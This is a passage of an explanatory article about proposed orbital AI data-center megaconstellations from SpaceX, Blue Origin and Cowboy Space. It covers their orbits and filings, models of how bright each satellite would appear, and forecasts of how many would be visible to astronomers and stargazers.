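# Orbital data centers and the night sky: brightness, harm to astronomy, and possible remedies

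## What have SpaceX and Blue Origin proposed, and what are astronomers warning of?

An orbital data center is a satellite that carries computing hardware for artificial intelligence (AI), draws power from large solar arrays and sheds heat through radiators. In 2026 several companies asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American commercial satellites, for permission to put such satellites into low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 km. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, made the largest request, for up to one million satellites. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, asked for up to 51,600. Astronomers warn that these satellites could reflect enough sunlight to change how the night sky looks everywhere on Earth and to spoil much of what telescopes record.

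### Power, cooling and the dawn-dusk orbit

Developers present orbital data centers as an alternative to those on the ground, which consume large amounts of electricity and water, as Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* explained. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its March reply to objectors, described satellites "harnessing abundant solar energy and radiative cooling". Both the power and the cooling require large surfaces. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1.4 kilowatts, and solar cells convert only a fraction of it, so a satellite full of AI chips needs hundreds of square meters of array. Nearly all of that electricity then turns into heat. Although space is cold, it has no air or water to carry the heat away as on the ground, so the satellite needs radiators to give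 it off as infrared radiation, the only way it can cool itself. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer and specialist in space sustainability, told Sky & Telescope in February 2026 that the result would be a "ginormous" structure, probably 100 meters from tip to tip.

The orbit matters as much as the hardware. In most low orbits a satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every circuit, roughly once every 90 minutes, and a data center there must run on batteries or pause its work. In the technical attachment to its application, SpaceX explained that it had chosen its orbits to maximize the time its satellites can generate solar power. About half of them would fly in sun-synchronous orbits, which work as follows. Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of any tilted orbit. At the right inclination (the angle between the orbit and the equator) the plane turns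 by just under one degree a day, which makes one full turn a year, and so it keeps the same angle to the Sun while Earth travels around it. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, a study by three astronomers at Canadian universities, give the condition for a circular orbit as

cos i ≈ −(2ω / 3J₂n) × (a / R)²

Here i is the inclination, ω the rate at which the orbital plane must turn, n the rate at which the satellite circles Earth, a the radius of the orbit, R the radius of Earth, and J₂ (about 0.00108) a measure of how flattened Earth is. For altitudes between 500 and 1,800 km, the inclination is between 97 and 104 degrees, so the satellites pass close to both poles.

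A dawn-dusk orbit is a sun-synchronous orbit whose plane stays close to the terminator, the line on Earth between day and night. A satellite in it crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time all year. The Sun is always on one side of the satellite, so the solar arrays can face it while the radiators stay in shade on the other side, where they shed heat better.

Boley and colleagues calculated that most of the proposed orbits would not receive continuous sunlight, although the plans are often described as providing it. Because Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit below about 1,400 km passes through Earth's shadow near one of the poles for some weeks around one solstice. All of the orbits in SpaceX's latest plan are below that height, and only the upper part of Blue Origin's range is above it.

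This geometry is unfortunate for anyone watching the sky. When a satellite is above the terminator, the ground below is dim because the Sun has just set or is about to rise, but the satellite, hundreds of kilometers up, is in full sunlight.

### The filings

SpaceX filed its application for orbital data centers on 30 January 2026, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The company called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", a term for a society that can use the entire energy output of its star. Blue Origin applied for Project Sunrise on 19 March, according to the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). GeekWire reported that Project Sunrise would exchange data through TeraWave, a separate network of 5,408 communications satellites that Blue Origin had already announced.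 A start-up, Cowboy Space Corporation, has applied for a third system, Stampede.

| System | Filed | Satellites | Orbits | Size of one satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | 30 January 2026 | up to 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km in the application, 550–1,002 km in the May update; about half sun-synchronous, half inclined at about 30° | 800 m², of which 100 m² is body and radiator |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | 19 March 2026 | up to 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous | not stated |
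| Cowboy Space, Stampede | 2026 | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, sun-synchronous | about 3,870 to 4,800 m² |

The filings do not fully specify how the satellites would be arranged. Boley and colleagues infer that the sun-synchronous satellites of SpaceX and Blue Origin would form two rings around Earth that cross in an X, and that Stampede would form a single ring. SpaceX's other satellites, in orbits inclined at about 30 degrees, would fill a broad band on either side of the equator and pass through Earth's shadow each time they circle Earth.

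In a letter to the FCC dated 29 May, SpaceX (2026) listed a maximum number of satellites for each of six groups of orbits and gave the total as 1,000,000, but the six maxima add up to 1,198,120. SpaceX may mean the million as a ceiling for the whole constellation, which would leave some groups partly empty, but it does not explain the difference in the letter. Boley and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and included all 1,198,120 satellites in their model, so their forecast counts for SpaceX describe a constellation about a fifth larger than the one the company asked for.

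The proposed satellite sizes have also changed. Details Musk released early in the year suggested satellites 170 meters across, according to Sky & Telescope. The May letter described a satellite of 3,000 kg and 800 square meters, about the area of three tennis courts. By early August SpaceX had also told the FCC that it might use satellites of 1,500 square meters, Boley and colleagues note. In late November Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gave a length of 70 to 75 meters. Cowboy Space's design is much larger. A sketch in one of its filings implies about 4,800 square meters of solar panel, more than twice the 2,250 square meters on the International Space Station, and another filing gives 3,870. No size is public for Project Sunrise, so Boley and colleagues assumed that its satellites would be the same size as SpaceX's. NASA objected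 to the application in early May, citing the project's scale and technical ambiguity, according to SatNews' *NASA Objects to Blue Origin’s “Project Sunrise”* (2026).

Starlink, SpaceX's broadband internet network, is the largest satellite constellation. Newsweek reported that SpaceX had more than 11,000 satellites in orbit in late November 2026, after about seven years of launches. One million would be some 90 times as many, and each would be much larger than the satellites now in low orbit. The applicants expect each satellite to work for about five years, so a full constellation would need 200,000 replacements a year, or roughly 550 a day. Astronomers use the word megaconstellation for systems in which one operator runs thousands of satellites or more and continually replaces them.

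SpaceX may not launch anywhere near a million satellites. Operators often apply for more orbits than they use, and SpaceX asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines and the associated surety bond, which suggests that the million is a maximum rather than a schedule. McDowell suggested in February that the filing might be a publicity stunt and did not expect the satellites "in the next few years". Boley and colleagues knew that operators overfile but still took the numbers at face value because several companies were proposing such extreme numbers at once. The plans are also worth taking seriously because even a small part of them would be large. If SpaceX launched one satellite in twenty, it would have 50,000 in orbit, about as many as all of Project Sunrise and more than four times today's Starlink.

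On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's application for a constellation it calls Starmind, with deployment deadlines running to 2040. Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that no other orbital data-center application had been approved by that day. By early December, the FCC had not announced a decision on Blue Origin's application. It will likely have to decide on more applications, as the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy think tank, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American.

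### The magnitude scale

Any forecast of what these satellites would do to the sky turns on how bright they would look, and astronomers measure that in magnitudes. The scale runs backwards: the lower the number, the brighter the object. A difference of five magnitudes corresponds to a factor of 100 in the light that reaches the observer, so a single magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. For two objects that deliver the amounts of light F₁ and F₂, the magnitudes differ by

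m₁ − m₂ = −2.5 log₁₀(F₁ / F₂)

Venus at its brightest has a magnitude of about −4.6. Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky, has a magnitude of −1.5, and Polaris, the North Star, has a magnitude of 2, so we receive about 25 times as much light from Sirius as from Polaris.

How faint a star people can see depends on where they are. Under a moderately light-polluted sky, people can see stars down to about magnitude 5, and Boley and colleagues count roughly 500 such stars above the horizon at a typical moment. From a very dark site, a person with excellent eyesight can see stars more than a magnitude fainter.

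The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body of professional astronomers, recommends that operators keep satellites at altitudes up to 550 km fainter than magnitude 7. That makes them just too faint to see with the unaided eye and also avoids the worst distortions in the detectors of large telescopes. Above 550 km, the recommended limit becomes fainter by 2.5 log₁₀(altitude / 550 km) magnitudes, because a higher satellite crosses the sky more slowly and its light falls for longer on each part of a detector. At 1,000 km, near the top of SpaceX's range, the limit is about magnitude 7.6.

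### The warnings

By 2020, before the data-center plans, astronomers were already studying the effects of 100,000 or more satellites, and some warned that visible satellites could become as numerous as visible stars. Boley and colleagues recall that others often dismissed these warnings as hyperbole. SpaceX has since applied for one million satellites.

John Barentine, an astronomer who runs the firm Dark Sky Consulting, told Sky & Telescope in February that the filings had too little technical detail to calculate how bright the satellites would be, but that their orbits alone worried him. He thought people in most parts of the world would probably see the satellites from dusk to dawn for much of the year, and he feared for stargazing as a hobby as well as for research. When the FCC gave its approval in November, the American Astronomical Society, which represents professional astronomers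 in the United States, said it was "disheartened and dismayed". It believes the decision will undermine decades of federal investment in observatories and the public's ability to enjoy the night sky.

The most widely circulated warning appeared in *Scientific American* on 20 August 2026, in Frommer's article *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever*. It described the results of *Rings in the Sky*, which Boley and colleagues had posted on 3 August. The three astronomers modeled the SpaceX, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space systems and found that, in the most extreme case, satellites could outnumber visible stars by 100 to one. Frommer also reported that the satellites' heat could interfere with infrared observations and their radio links with radio astronomy. According to the article, telescopes in Antarctica, which rely on the long polar night, would have bright satellites overhead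 for much of it, and satellites would also appear in images taken by space telescopes.

The figure of 100 to one assumes that the companies do little to dim their satellites, as Boley and colleagues say in their abstract. The animation at the top of Frommer's article, made by Shane Ross, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, simulates 500,000 of SpaceX's satellites, half the number in the application, as a person in Blacksburg, Virginia, would see them 80 minutes after sunset. It runs at ten times actual speed and shows the satellites forming brilliant rings across the sky. According to the caption, the simulation assumes that nothing is done to reduce the satellites' reflectivity, but SpaceX does dim its Starlink satellites and would presumably do the same for its data centers.

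Ross also made a second animation, which differs only in how much sunlight each satellite reflects to the ground. He based the data centers' brightness on measurements of real Starlink satellites, which SpaceX has designed to reflect less light. In this version, the rings become scattered, faint points, barely visible in the evening sky. Frommer presents it as a sense of the best case, which may well be optimistic, since SpaceX has yet to show that it can dim an 800-square-meter satellite as well as it has dimmed much smaller ones.

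## How bright would a single data-center satellite be?

Ross's two animations differ because they assume different brightnesses for a single satellite. Two groups of researchers have estimated this brightness for SpaceX's data centers, and their typical values differ by about five magnitudes, or a factor of 100 in brightness.

### What sets the brightness

Nearly all the visible light that reaches the ground from a satellite is reflected sunlight. The amount is proportional to the satellite's area and to its reflectivity, the share of incoming light it reflects. It falls with the square of the distance, so a satellite twice as far away delivers a quarter of the light and looks 1.5 magnitudes fainter.

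Brightness also depends on the phase angle, which is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer. The same angle gives the Moon its phases. When the angle is small, the observer sees the fully lit side, and when it is close to 180 degrees, the observer sees mostly the dark side. A satellite directly overhead at sunset has a phase angle of 90 degrees, like a half Moon.

The direction of reflected light depends on the surface. Matte white paint reflects diffusely, scattering light in all directions, so every observer who can see the lit surface receives some of it. Smooth glass reflects specularly, like a mirror. The light leaves in a narrow beam at the same angle at which it arrived, so an observer sees a flash inside the beam and almost nothing outside it. A data-center satellite would have both kinds of surface, since its radiators would probably be white or silvery and its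 solar arrays dark and smooth.

### The satellite as a matt sphere

Boley and colleagues avoided the details of any one design. They replaced each satellite with a sphere that reflects diffusely and calculated its magnitude as

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀{(2ζ / 3π²) × [(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ]} + 5 log₁₀ R + kχ

V is the magnitude in yellow-green light, close to what the eye perceives, and −26.77 is the magnitude of the Sun. The quantity ζ is the satellite's cross-sectional area multiplied by its reflectivity, φ is the phase angle in radians, and R is the distance in meters. In the last term, which describes dimming by the atmosphere, k is 0.15 magnitudes and χ is the amount of air in the line of sight, equal to 1 straight up and larger toward the horizon.

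SpaceX's satellite has an area of 800 square meters and an assumed reflectivity of 0.2, so ζ is 160 square meters. At a distance of 1,000 km and a phase angle of 90 degrees, the expression in square brackets equals 1, and the one in braces equals 320 / 3π², or about 10.8. The logarithm term contributes −2.58 magnitudes and the distance term contributes +30. Adding the formula's remaining term gives a magnitude of about 0.6, which would make the satellite about as bright as some of the brightest stars. If the satellite is overhead, the atmosphere would dim it by 0.15 magnitudes.

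The sphere is 1.2 magnitudes brighter than this result at a phase angle near zero and 1.2 magnitudes fainter at 120 degrees. At 550 km, the bottom of SpaceX's updated range, a satellite overhead at sunset would have a magnitude of about −0.7.

Boley and colleagues model the satellite as a matt sphere, which no real satellite is, and present the result as a reference value. They chose this model because, in their earlier work, it reproduced the average brightness of Starlink satellites observed in 2020 and 2021. The reflectivity of 0.2 also comes from that work. They expect that any serious effort to dim a satellite would make it much fainter than the sphere. A more exact calculation would need the satellites' materials, shapes and orientations, which, to their knowledge, no operator of a megaconstellation has published in full.

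### How much dimming the magnitude-7 limit requires

The IAU's magnitude-7 limit tightens to about 7.65 at an altitude of 1,000 km. The sphere at that distance has a magnitude of 0.65, which is 7 magnitudes brighter than the limit, or a factor of 10^(0.4 × 7), about 630. To meet the limit, SpaceX would have to cut the reflected light to about 1/630 of what the sphere reflects.

Meeting the brightness limit is harder in a lower orbit, even though the limit is looser there. The brightness of a satellite overhead increases with the inverse square of its altitude, but the allowed brightness increases only in inverse proportion to altitude. At 550 km, the satellite would therefore have to be made about 1,150 times fainter.

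The brightness limit is meant to prevent detector distortions, which begin when light is so bright that pixels no longer respond in proportion to it. A satellite this bright can leave ghost trails in parts of the image it never crossed.

### A model built from separate surfaces

Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers*, took the opposite approach and modeled the parts of a satellite one by one. They wanted to know what SpaceX's constellation would do to the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is beginning a ten-year survey of the sky with a very wide field of view. Their satellite is an enlarged Starlink with three kinds of surface:

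- a body of about 7 by 3.5 meters, which reflects light like that of a recent Starlink satellite, the V2 Mini;
- a solar array large enough to supply 400 kilowatts, with the reflective properties of an earlier Starlink array;
- a flat radiator with 110 square meters on each side, which reflects 90 percent of the light that hits it, diffusely.

The researchers modeled the body and the array using laboratory measurements of how much light the material reflects in each direction, depending on where the light comes from. Optical engineers call this a bidirectional reflectance distribution function. It allows the model to account for the difference between an ordinary view of the array and one in which the observer stands in the mirror beam.

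The researchers then simulated a year of Rubin's observations with nearly a million satellites at altitudes between 686 and 1,002 km. Sunlit satellites brighter than magnitude 12.5 crossed the telescope's field of view about nine million times. Their magnitudes cluster around 6, where diffuse and weakly directional reflection dominates. A smaller group, at magnitudes of 2 to 4, comes from near-specular reflection off the arrays. About 84 percent of the crossings are brighter than magnitude 7, and about 2.5 percent are brighter than magnitude 2. The share brighter than the IAU's limit must be larger than 84 percent, because the limit at these altitudes is between magnitudes 7.2 and 7.65.

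A typical satellite in this model needs far less dimming than the sphere. SpaceX would have to reduce the satellite's light by a factor of about 4.6 to dim it from magnitude 6 to 7.65.

### Why the estimates differ

Boley and colleagues write that the range of brightness in their model corresponds "roughly" to the range found by Jangid and colleagues. Both models contain satellites of magnitude 2 and magnitude 6, but most satellites are near the bright end of the range in the sphere model and near the faint end in the surface model. On a winter evening at 30 degrees latitude, three in five of the sphere model's SpaceX satellites brighter than magnitude 7 are also brighter than magnitude 3. In the surface model, a satellite reaches magnitude 3 when its array comes close to reflecting the Sun straight at the telescope.

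Size cannot explain the difference in brightness. The surface model scales its array from a reference panel that generates 25 kilowatts from 105 square meters, so a 400-kilowatt array would cover about 1,680 square meters, more than twice the sphere model's 800. With an array the size of the one in SpaceX's May letter, the satellites of Jangid and colleagues would be up to a magnitude fainter, which would widen the difference.

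Shape and orientation matter much more. For a flat matt panel, Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues (2026), in *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites*, give the light that reaches an observer as

F = ρ F₀ A cos θᵢ cos θₑ / (π d²)

Here F₀ is the incoming light, ρ the reflectivity, A the area and d the distance. θᵢ and θₑ are the angles between the direction the panel faces and the directions to the light source and the observer. When a satellite passes overhead at sunset with its array facing the Sun, an observer directly below is at 90 degrees to the direction the array faces. cos θₑ is then zero, so the panel is edge-on and contributes no light, however large it is. A sphere in the same position would still appear as a half-lit disk.

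Solar arrays also reflect most of their light in or near the mirror direction, so an array that points exactly at the Sun sends that light back toward the Sun. Jangid and colleagues tilted their simulated arrays 20 degrees from the Sun toward the ground. They describe this as common practice, in which the operator installs a slightly oversized array, points it a little off the Sun and turns it back as the cells age. Tilting a mirror by 20 degrees turns its reflected beam by 40 degrees, and in the simulation some of these beams reach the telescope.

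Part of the gap comes from distance. Rubin observes down to 15 degrees above the horizon. At that angle, a satellite orbiting at 1,000 km is about 2,400 km away and 1.9 magnitudes fainter than it would be directly overhead. The simulated crossings also include the hours after twilight, when the satellites still in sunlight are fainter on average. The worked example for the sphere describes a closer satellite at a less favorable time for stargazers.

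Neither model has been tested on an orbital data center of this size, but measurements of existing spacecraft give some guidance. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy 2026) cites magnitudes of 6 to 7.5 for Starlink satellites with about 105 square meters of solar panel. For that area at 1,000 km, the sphere formula gives 2.9, which is at least 3 magnitudes too bright. SpaceX has worked to dim these satellites. The formula does better for the International Space Station, which was not designed to be faint. Caddy and colleagues count about 4,250 square meters of surface on the station and report a median magnitude of −1.1 in daylight. For that area, at a phase angle of 90 degrees, the formula gives between −2.7 at 500 km and −1.2 at 1,000 km. The comparison is rough because daylight reflected by Earth also lit the station, but the formula comes within a magnitude or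 two of the measured brightness.

The sphere model is therefore a reasonable guide to the brightness of a large satellite without effective dimming, and the surface model is a reasonable guide for one that SpaceX builds with the materials of its current Starlinks. A simple scaling supports using the surface model this way. A satellite of 800 square meters has 7.6 times the area of a Starlink array. If it were equally dim per square meter, it would look 2.2 magnitudes brighter at the same distance, or about magnitude 4 to 5 near 550 km and 5 to 6.5 near 1,000 km.

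What people will see with the unaided eye depends on which estimate is more accurate. A satellite of magnitude 0.6 is obvious even from a city, while one of magnitude 6 is invisible from a suburb and barely visible from a very dark place. The faintest object visible under a moderately light-polluted sky is usually about magnitude 5, so the choice of model can determine whether most of the constellation is visible there. The choice matters less for large telescopes because the typical satellite is brighter than the IAU's limit in both models.

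Jangid and colleagues' surface model leaves out earthshine, the sunlight that Earth reflects onto a satellite, which Caddy and colleagues regard as critically important for predicting brightness. The model also assumes that the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun apart from a wobble of 5 degrees. If one white face of 110 square meters turned so that both the Sun and the observer were at 45 degrees to it, the flat-panel formula would give a magnitude of about 0.2 at 1,000 km. The radiator alone would then outshine the whole sphere, so how well the satellites hold their orientation will matter as much as their paint. SpaceX has a strong reason to keep its radiators out of the sunlight, since they cool better in shade, and it told the FCC in March that brightness mitigation is ["a core design criterion"].

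### How large the satellites will be

Area is the simplest quantity in these calculations, but companies keep revising it. In June, SpaceX described a first version, AI1. Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026) reported that it would be about 70 meters across, with computers that draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The average matches SpaceX's plan for the whole constellation, which Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) put at 120 gigawatts for a million satellites.

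These figures fit the 800 square meters in the May letter. Subtracting the body and radiator leaves about 700 square meters of array, enough for roughly 170 kilowatts at the ratio Jangid and colleagues use. Their 400-kilowatt satellite is far more powerful than AI1, but later versions may reach that level. SpaceX's larger option of 1,500 square meters would come close to that, and Caddy and colleagues assume 1,400 square meters for Starmind. Starcloud, a start-up that has applied for up to 88,000 data-center satellites, has mentioned 1,320 square meters.

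The radiators could grow as well. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite* reports that AI1 would have up to 110 square meters of them, while the space station uses 422 square meters to shed roughly 70 kilowatts. AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much heat per square meter as the station does. Hotter radiators can do that, but if SpaceX has to enlarge them, the added white surface will be harder to hide than dark solar cells.

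The table lists the brightness for each of these areas, calculated with the sphere formula for a distance and altitude of 1,000 km, a phase angle of 90 degrees and a reflectivity of 0.2. The values don't include atmospheric dimming.

| Design | Area (m²) | Magnitude of the sphere | Dimming needed to reach 7.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May letter | 800 | 0.6 | 630-fold |
| Starcloud | 1,320 | 0.1 | 1,000-fold |
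| SpaceX, larger option | 1,500 | 0.0 | 1,200-fold |
| Array of the 400-kilowatt model | 1,680 | −0.2 | 1,300-fold |
| Cowboy Space, smaller figure | 3,870 | −1.1 | 3,100-fold |
| Cowboy Space, from its sketch | 4,800 | −1.3 | 3,800-fold |

Across this range of sizes, the brightness changes by only two magnitudes, which is less than the uncertainty from how the surfaces reflect light.

Some accounts of orbital data centers describe a much larger structure. Marcy calculated how a single platform generating 5 gigawatts would look. With cells of 25 percent efficiency, it would need about 15 square kilometers of array, a square nearly 4 km on each side. Scaling up from the brightness of a Starlink satellite, the array would be 140,000 times brighter than the satellite, with a magnitude between −5.5 and −7, brighter than Venus. At an altitude of 550 km it would be 0.42 degrees across, almost as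 wide as the full Moon, so people could make out its shape.

Marcy also expects the platform to hide stars for several seconds at a time. That seems too long, since a structure 4 km wide moving overhead at about 7.6 km per second would pass in front of a star in roughly half a second.

The platform resembles a concept that Starcloud described in 2024, not the satellites in the FCC applications. Its area is about 19,000 times that of one of SpaceX's satellites. Marcy's paper lists the SpaceX and Blue Origin applications as examples of the trend, but magnitude −6 is not a forecast for a Starmind satellite.

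### Glints, failures and satellites in transit

The typical magnitude applies to a working satellite in its final orbit, seen from outside any mirror beam. Some of the brightest events would occur when one of these conditions isn't met.

Even a small flat surface on a satellite can produce a bright glint. The Sun appears about half a degree wide, so a flat mirror 1,000 km away reflects a spot of sunlight about 9 km wide onto the ground. One square meter of perfectly flat glass that reflects a tenth of the sunlight would look as bright as Venus to anyone inside the spot, for the second or so it takes to pass. Real panels are not perfectly flat, so they spread the beam, which makes the flash weaker but visible to more people. Boley and colleagues warn that unless designers account for this risk, panels, radiators or parts of the satellite's body could cause regular flares, as the antennas of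 the first Iridium communications satellites did.

Dimming methods that rely on orientation, such as steering glints away from the ground, work only while operators control the satellite. A failed satellite may tumble and send flashes in changing directions. About 1 percent of Starlink satellites have failed in orbit. At that rate, about 10,000 of every million data-center satellites launched would fail, each with hundreds of square meters of reflective surface.

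Satellites also spend time below their final orbits. Based on Starlink's behavior, Boley and colleagues assume that each satellite takes two months to climb and two to descend in a five-year life. About 7 percent of the constellation would then be climbing or descending at any moment. For SpaceX, that is about 70,000 satellites, more than six times the number of Starlinks now in orbit.

A satellite's brightness depends on how its operator flies it. In *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites*, Mallama, Cole and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,938 observations of Amazon's internet satellites. Satellites still climbing to their operating height had a mean magnitude of 6.10, compared with 6.43 for those that had reached it. The climbing satellites looked brighter only because they were closer. When the researchers adjusted all the measurements to a distance of 1,000 km,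 the climbing satellites were fainter, at 7.05 compared with 6.83. So a satellite doesn't necessarily reflect more light while climbing, although this may not hold for data centers that unfold much larger arrays on the way up.

### Satellites in moonlight

A satellite in Earth's shadow gets no direct sunlight, but moonlight can still reach it. Caddy and colleagues observed the International Space Station from Sydney around the full Moon of June 2025 with a 0.6-meter telescope. Its median magnitude across 147 detections was 12.0, far too faint to see with the naked eye. Much of the light was moonlight reflected from Earth's surface onto the underside of the station. The researchers added moonlight to an existing model of satellite brightness, and its predictions agreed with the measurements to within 0.03 magnitudes on average, with a scatter of 0.8.

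Moonlight is about 400,000 times weaker than sunlight, a difference of 14 magnitudes. An early Starlink satellite that is magnitude 6 in sunlight would therefore be about magnitude 20 in moonlight. If a Starmind satellite has 1,400 square meters of similar material, by the same scaling it would be near magnitude 15.5 in moonlight, thousands of times too faint to see with the naked eye.

Caddy and colleagues found that moonlit data centers would probably be too faint to disturb the Rubin Observatory much. This includes the kilometer-scale Starcloud platform, which they model with 16 square kilometers of surface. The platform would have a magnitude of about 5.3 in moonlight, and before calculating the streaks in Rubin's images, they call the possible consequences for astronomy "potentially devastating". But such a wide object would spread its light over a broad band of the image, and the band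 would move quickly, so little light would fall on any one pixel.

The paper also wrongly states that the FCC had approved SpaceX's million satellites. When the paper appeared in September 2026, the FCC had only accepted the application for filing, and it approved the application two months later. The mistake does not affect the brightness calculations.

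## How many would be visible, and when and where?

People on the ground can see a satellite if it is above the horizon, in sunlight and bright enough to stand out against the sky. The first two conditions depend on the satellite's orbit, the observer's latitude, the date and the time, so astronomers can calculate them with little uncertainty. Brightness is much less certain, and estimates for a single data-center satellite differ by a factor of about 100.

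### Why satellites stay sunlit after dusk

At sunset, the observer passes into Earth's shadow, but a satellite overhead is high enough to remain in sunlight. As the Sun sinks farther below the horizon, the upper edge of the shadow climbs until it reaches the satellite. Hainaut and Williams (2020), in *Impact of satellite constellations on astronomical observations with ESO telescopes*, worked out when this happens from a right triangle. Its corners are the center of Earth, the satellite and the point where the last ray of sunlight grazes the ground. A satellite overhead goes dark when the Sun is at an angle γ₀ below the horizon, given by

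cos γ₀ = R / (R + h)

where R is the radius of Earth, 6,375 km, and h is the satellite's altitude. At 550 km, the ratio is 6,375 / 6,925, or 0.921, and the angle is 23.0 degrees. At 1,000 km it is 30.2 degrees. Astronomers count full night from the moment the Sun is 18 degrees below the horizon, so satellites at both heights are still in sunlight overhead when the sky is already as dark as it will get.

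Satellites low in the sky on the Sun's side stay lit even longer, until the Sun is twice as far below the horizon. Hainaut and Williams approximate the lit share of an evenly spread constellation as falling steadily from 100 percent at sunset to zero at that point.

| Altitude | Sun's depth when a satellite overhead goes dark | Sun's depth when the last satellite goes dark | Share still lit when full night begins |
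|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km | 23.0° | 46.0° | 61% |
| 1,000 km | 30.2° | 60.4° | 70% |
| 1,400 km | 34.9° | 69.8° | 74% |
| 2,000 km | 40.4° | 80.9° | 78% |

At the equator, around the equinoxes, the Sun sinks 15 degrees an hour. A satellite overhead at 550 km therefore goes dark about an hour and a half after sunset, and one at 1,000 km after two hours. Farther from the equator, the Sun sets at a slant and takes longer to reach the same depth. At 50° N on midsummer night, the Sun never gets lower than 16.6 degrees below the horizon, so a satellite passing overhead at 550 km is in sunlight at any hour of the night.

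Measurements of today's satellites show the same pattern. *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (Rayworth, Vida and colleagues, 2026) reports 24,812 passes by 5,118 satellites, recorded by six cameras in Ontario over 36 nights in late 2024. The vast majority came within two hours of sunset or sunrise. From these data, the paper estimates that a person at a dark site would see roughly 140 satellites across the whole sky at any moment during those hours.

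They also calculated how long a constellation stays in view each night while the Sun is at least 12 degrees below the horizon. A constellation at 550 km stays in view for about 3.3 hours at any latitude between 35° S and 35° N, all year round. At 1,200 km, it stays in view for 7 to 10 hours, which is most of the night. SpaceX's data centers would fly between 550 and 1,002 km, so many would stay in view longer than most Starlinks do.

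Toward the end of this period, the few satellites that remain are low in the sky. *The Sky Distribution and Magnitudes of Starlink Satellites by the Year 2027* (2022) forecast 89 Starlinks brighter than magnitude 7 when the Sun is 18 degrees below the horizon. When the Sun is 30 degrees below, the number falls to 19, none more than 30 degrees above the horizon.

For ordinary constellations, summer is the worst season because the Sun stays close to the horizon all night. *Visibility Predictions for Near-Future Satellite Megaconstellations* (2021) found the heaviest light pollution near latitude 50, where the number of sunlit satellites high in the summer sky does not drop even at midnight. Data centers in dawn-dusk orbits would reverse this seasonal pattern.

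### How a ring crosses the sky

A ring of satellites in dawn-dusk orbits keeps its place relative to the Sun while Earth turns beneath it. Each observer passes under the ring twice a day, around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. solar time. In solar time the Sun is highest at noon, and clocks may differ from it by an hour or more.

Marcy calculated how quickly the ring would leave the sky. At an altitude of 500 km, it sets when the observer has moved 22 degrees away from it, measured at the center of Earth. Earth turns that far in about 90 minutes, so near the equator a ring overhead at 6 p.m. is on the western horizon by 7:30. At 1,000 km, the angle is 30 degrees and the descent takes two hours. Before dawn, the ring rises in the east and climbs in the same way. At low latitudes, most of the ring's satellites are still in sunlight when they set.

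A ring also concentrates satellites overhead. When a ring at 1,000 km passes directly over an observer, about 60 of its 360 degrees are above the horizon, so the observer has about a sixth of its satellites in the sky at once. If the same satellites were spread evenly around the globe, only about 7 percent would be above the horizon.

The paired rings of SpaceX and Blue Origin form an X because one satellite stream crosses the equator northward at 6 p.m., the other crosses it southward at that hour, and neither passes exactly over the poles. In *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky* (Pultarova, 2026), Samantha Lawler, one of the astronomers behind *Rings in the Sky*, says that people near the equator would see the X, while people farther north would see two separate bands. At the inclinations these orbits need, the rings would pass over latitude 30 about 40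 minutes apart, and over latitude 50 about 80 minutes apart.

### Why only high rings have sunlight all year

The triangle that describes a satellite over an observer's head also explains why dawn-dusk orbits need an altitude of about 1,400 km to stay in sunlight all year. At the December solstice, the North Pole is 23.4 degrees inside the night side of Earth. A dawn-dusk orbit doesn't pass exactly over the pole but misses it by i − 90 degrees, where i is the inclination. For one of the two rings in an X, the miss is on the night side, and the two angles add up. Boley and colleagues give the lowest altitude that stays in sunlight as

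h = R × {1 / cos(23.4° + i − 90°) − 1}

The inclination depends on altitude. At 1,400 km it is 101.4 degrees, so the northernmost part of the ring lies 34.8 degrees beyond the terminator. Earth's shadow reaches almost exactly 1,400 km there.

Each lower ring has only one eclipse season a year. Six months later the South Pole is dark, but the ring passes it on the day side, where the shadow is too low to reach the satellites. The formula gives a season of about eight weeks for a ring at 1,000 km and about three months for SpaceX's lowest ring, at 565 km. The second ring of the X has its season at the opposite solstice, near the opposite pole.

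When satellites in a ring are eclipsed, observers see a gap. In the December simulations, the northern sections of one SpaceX ring and of Cowboy Space's only ring are dark. Part of one Blue Origin ring is also missing, but the gap is harder to notice because that company's orbits extend up to 1,800 km.

### What Boley, Lawler and Rein simulated

*Rings in the Sky* covers Cowboy Space's single ring, Blue Origin's crossed rings, and SpaceX's crossed rings and shell. The simulated SpaceX system has 598,720 satellites in its rings and 599,400 in its shell. The shell satellites orbit at inclinations of 26 to 32 degrees, so they stay over the tropics and subtropics.

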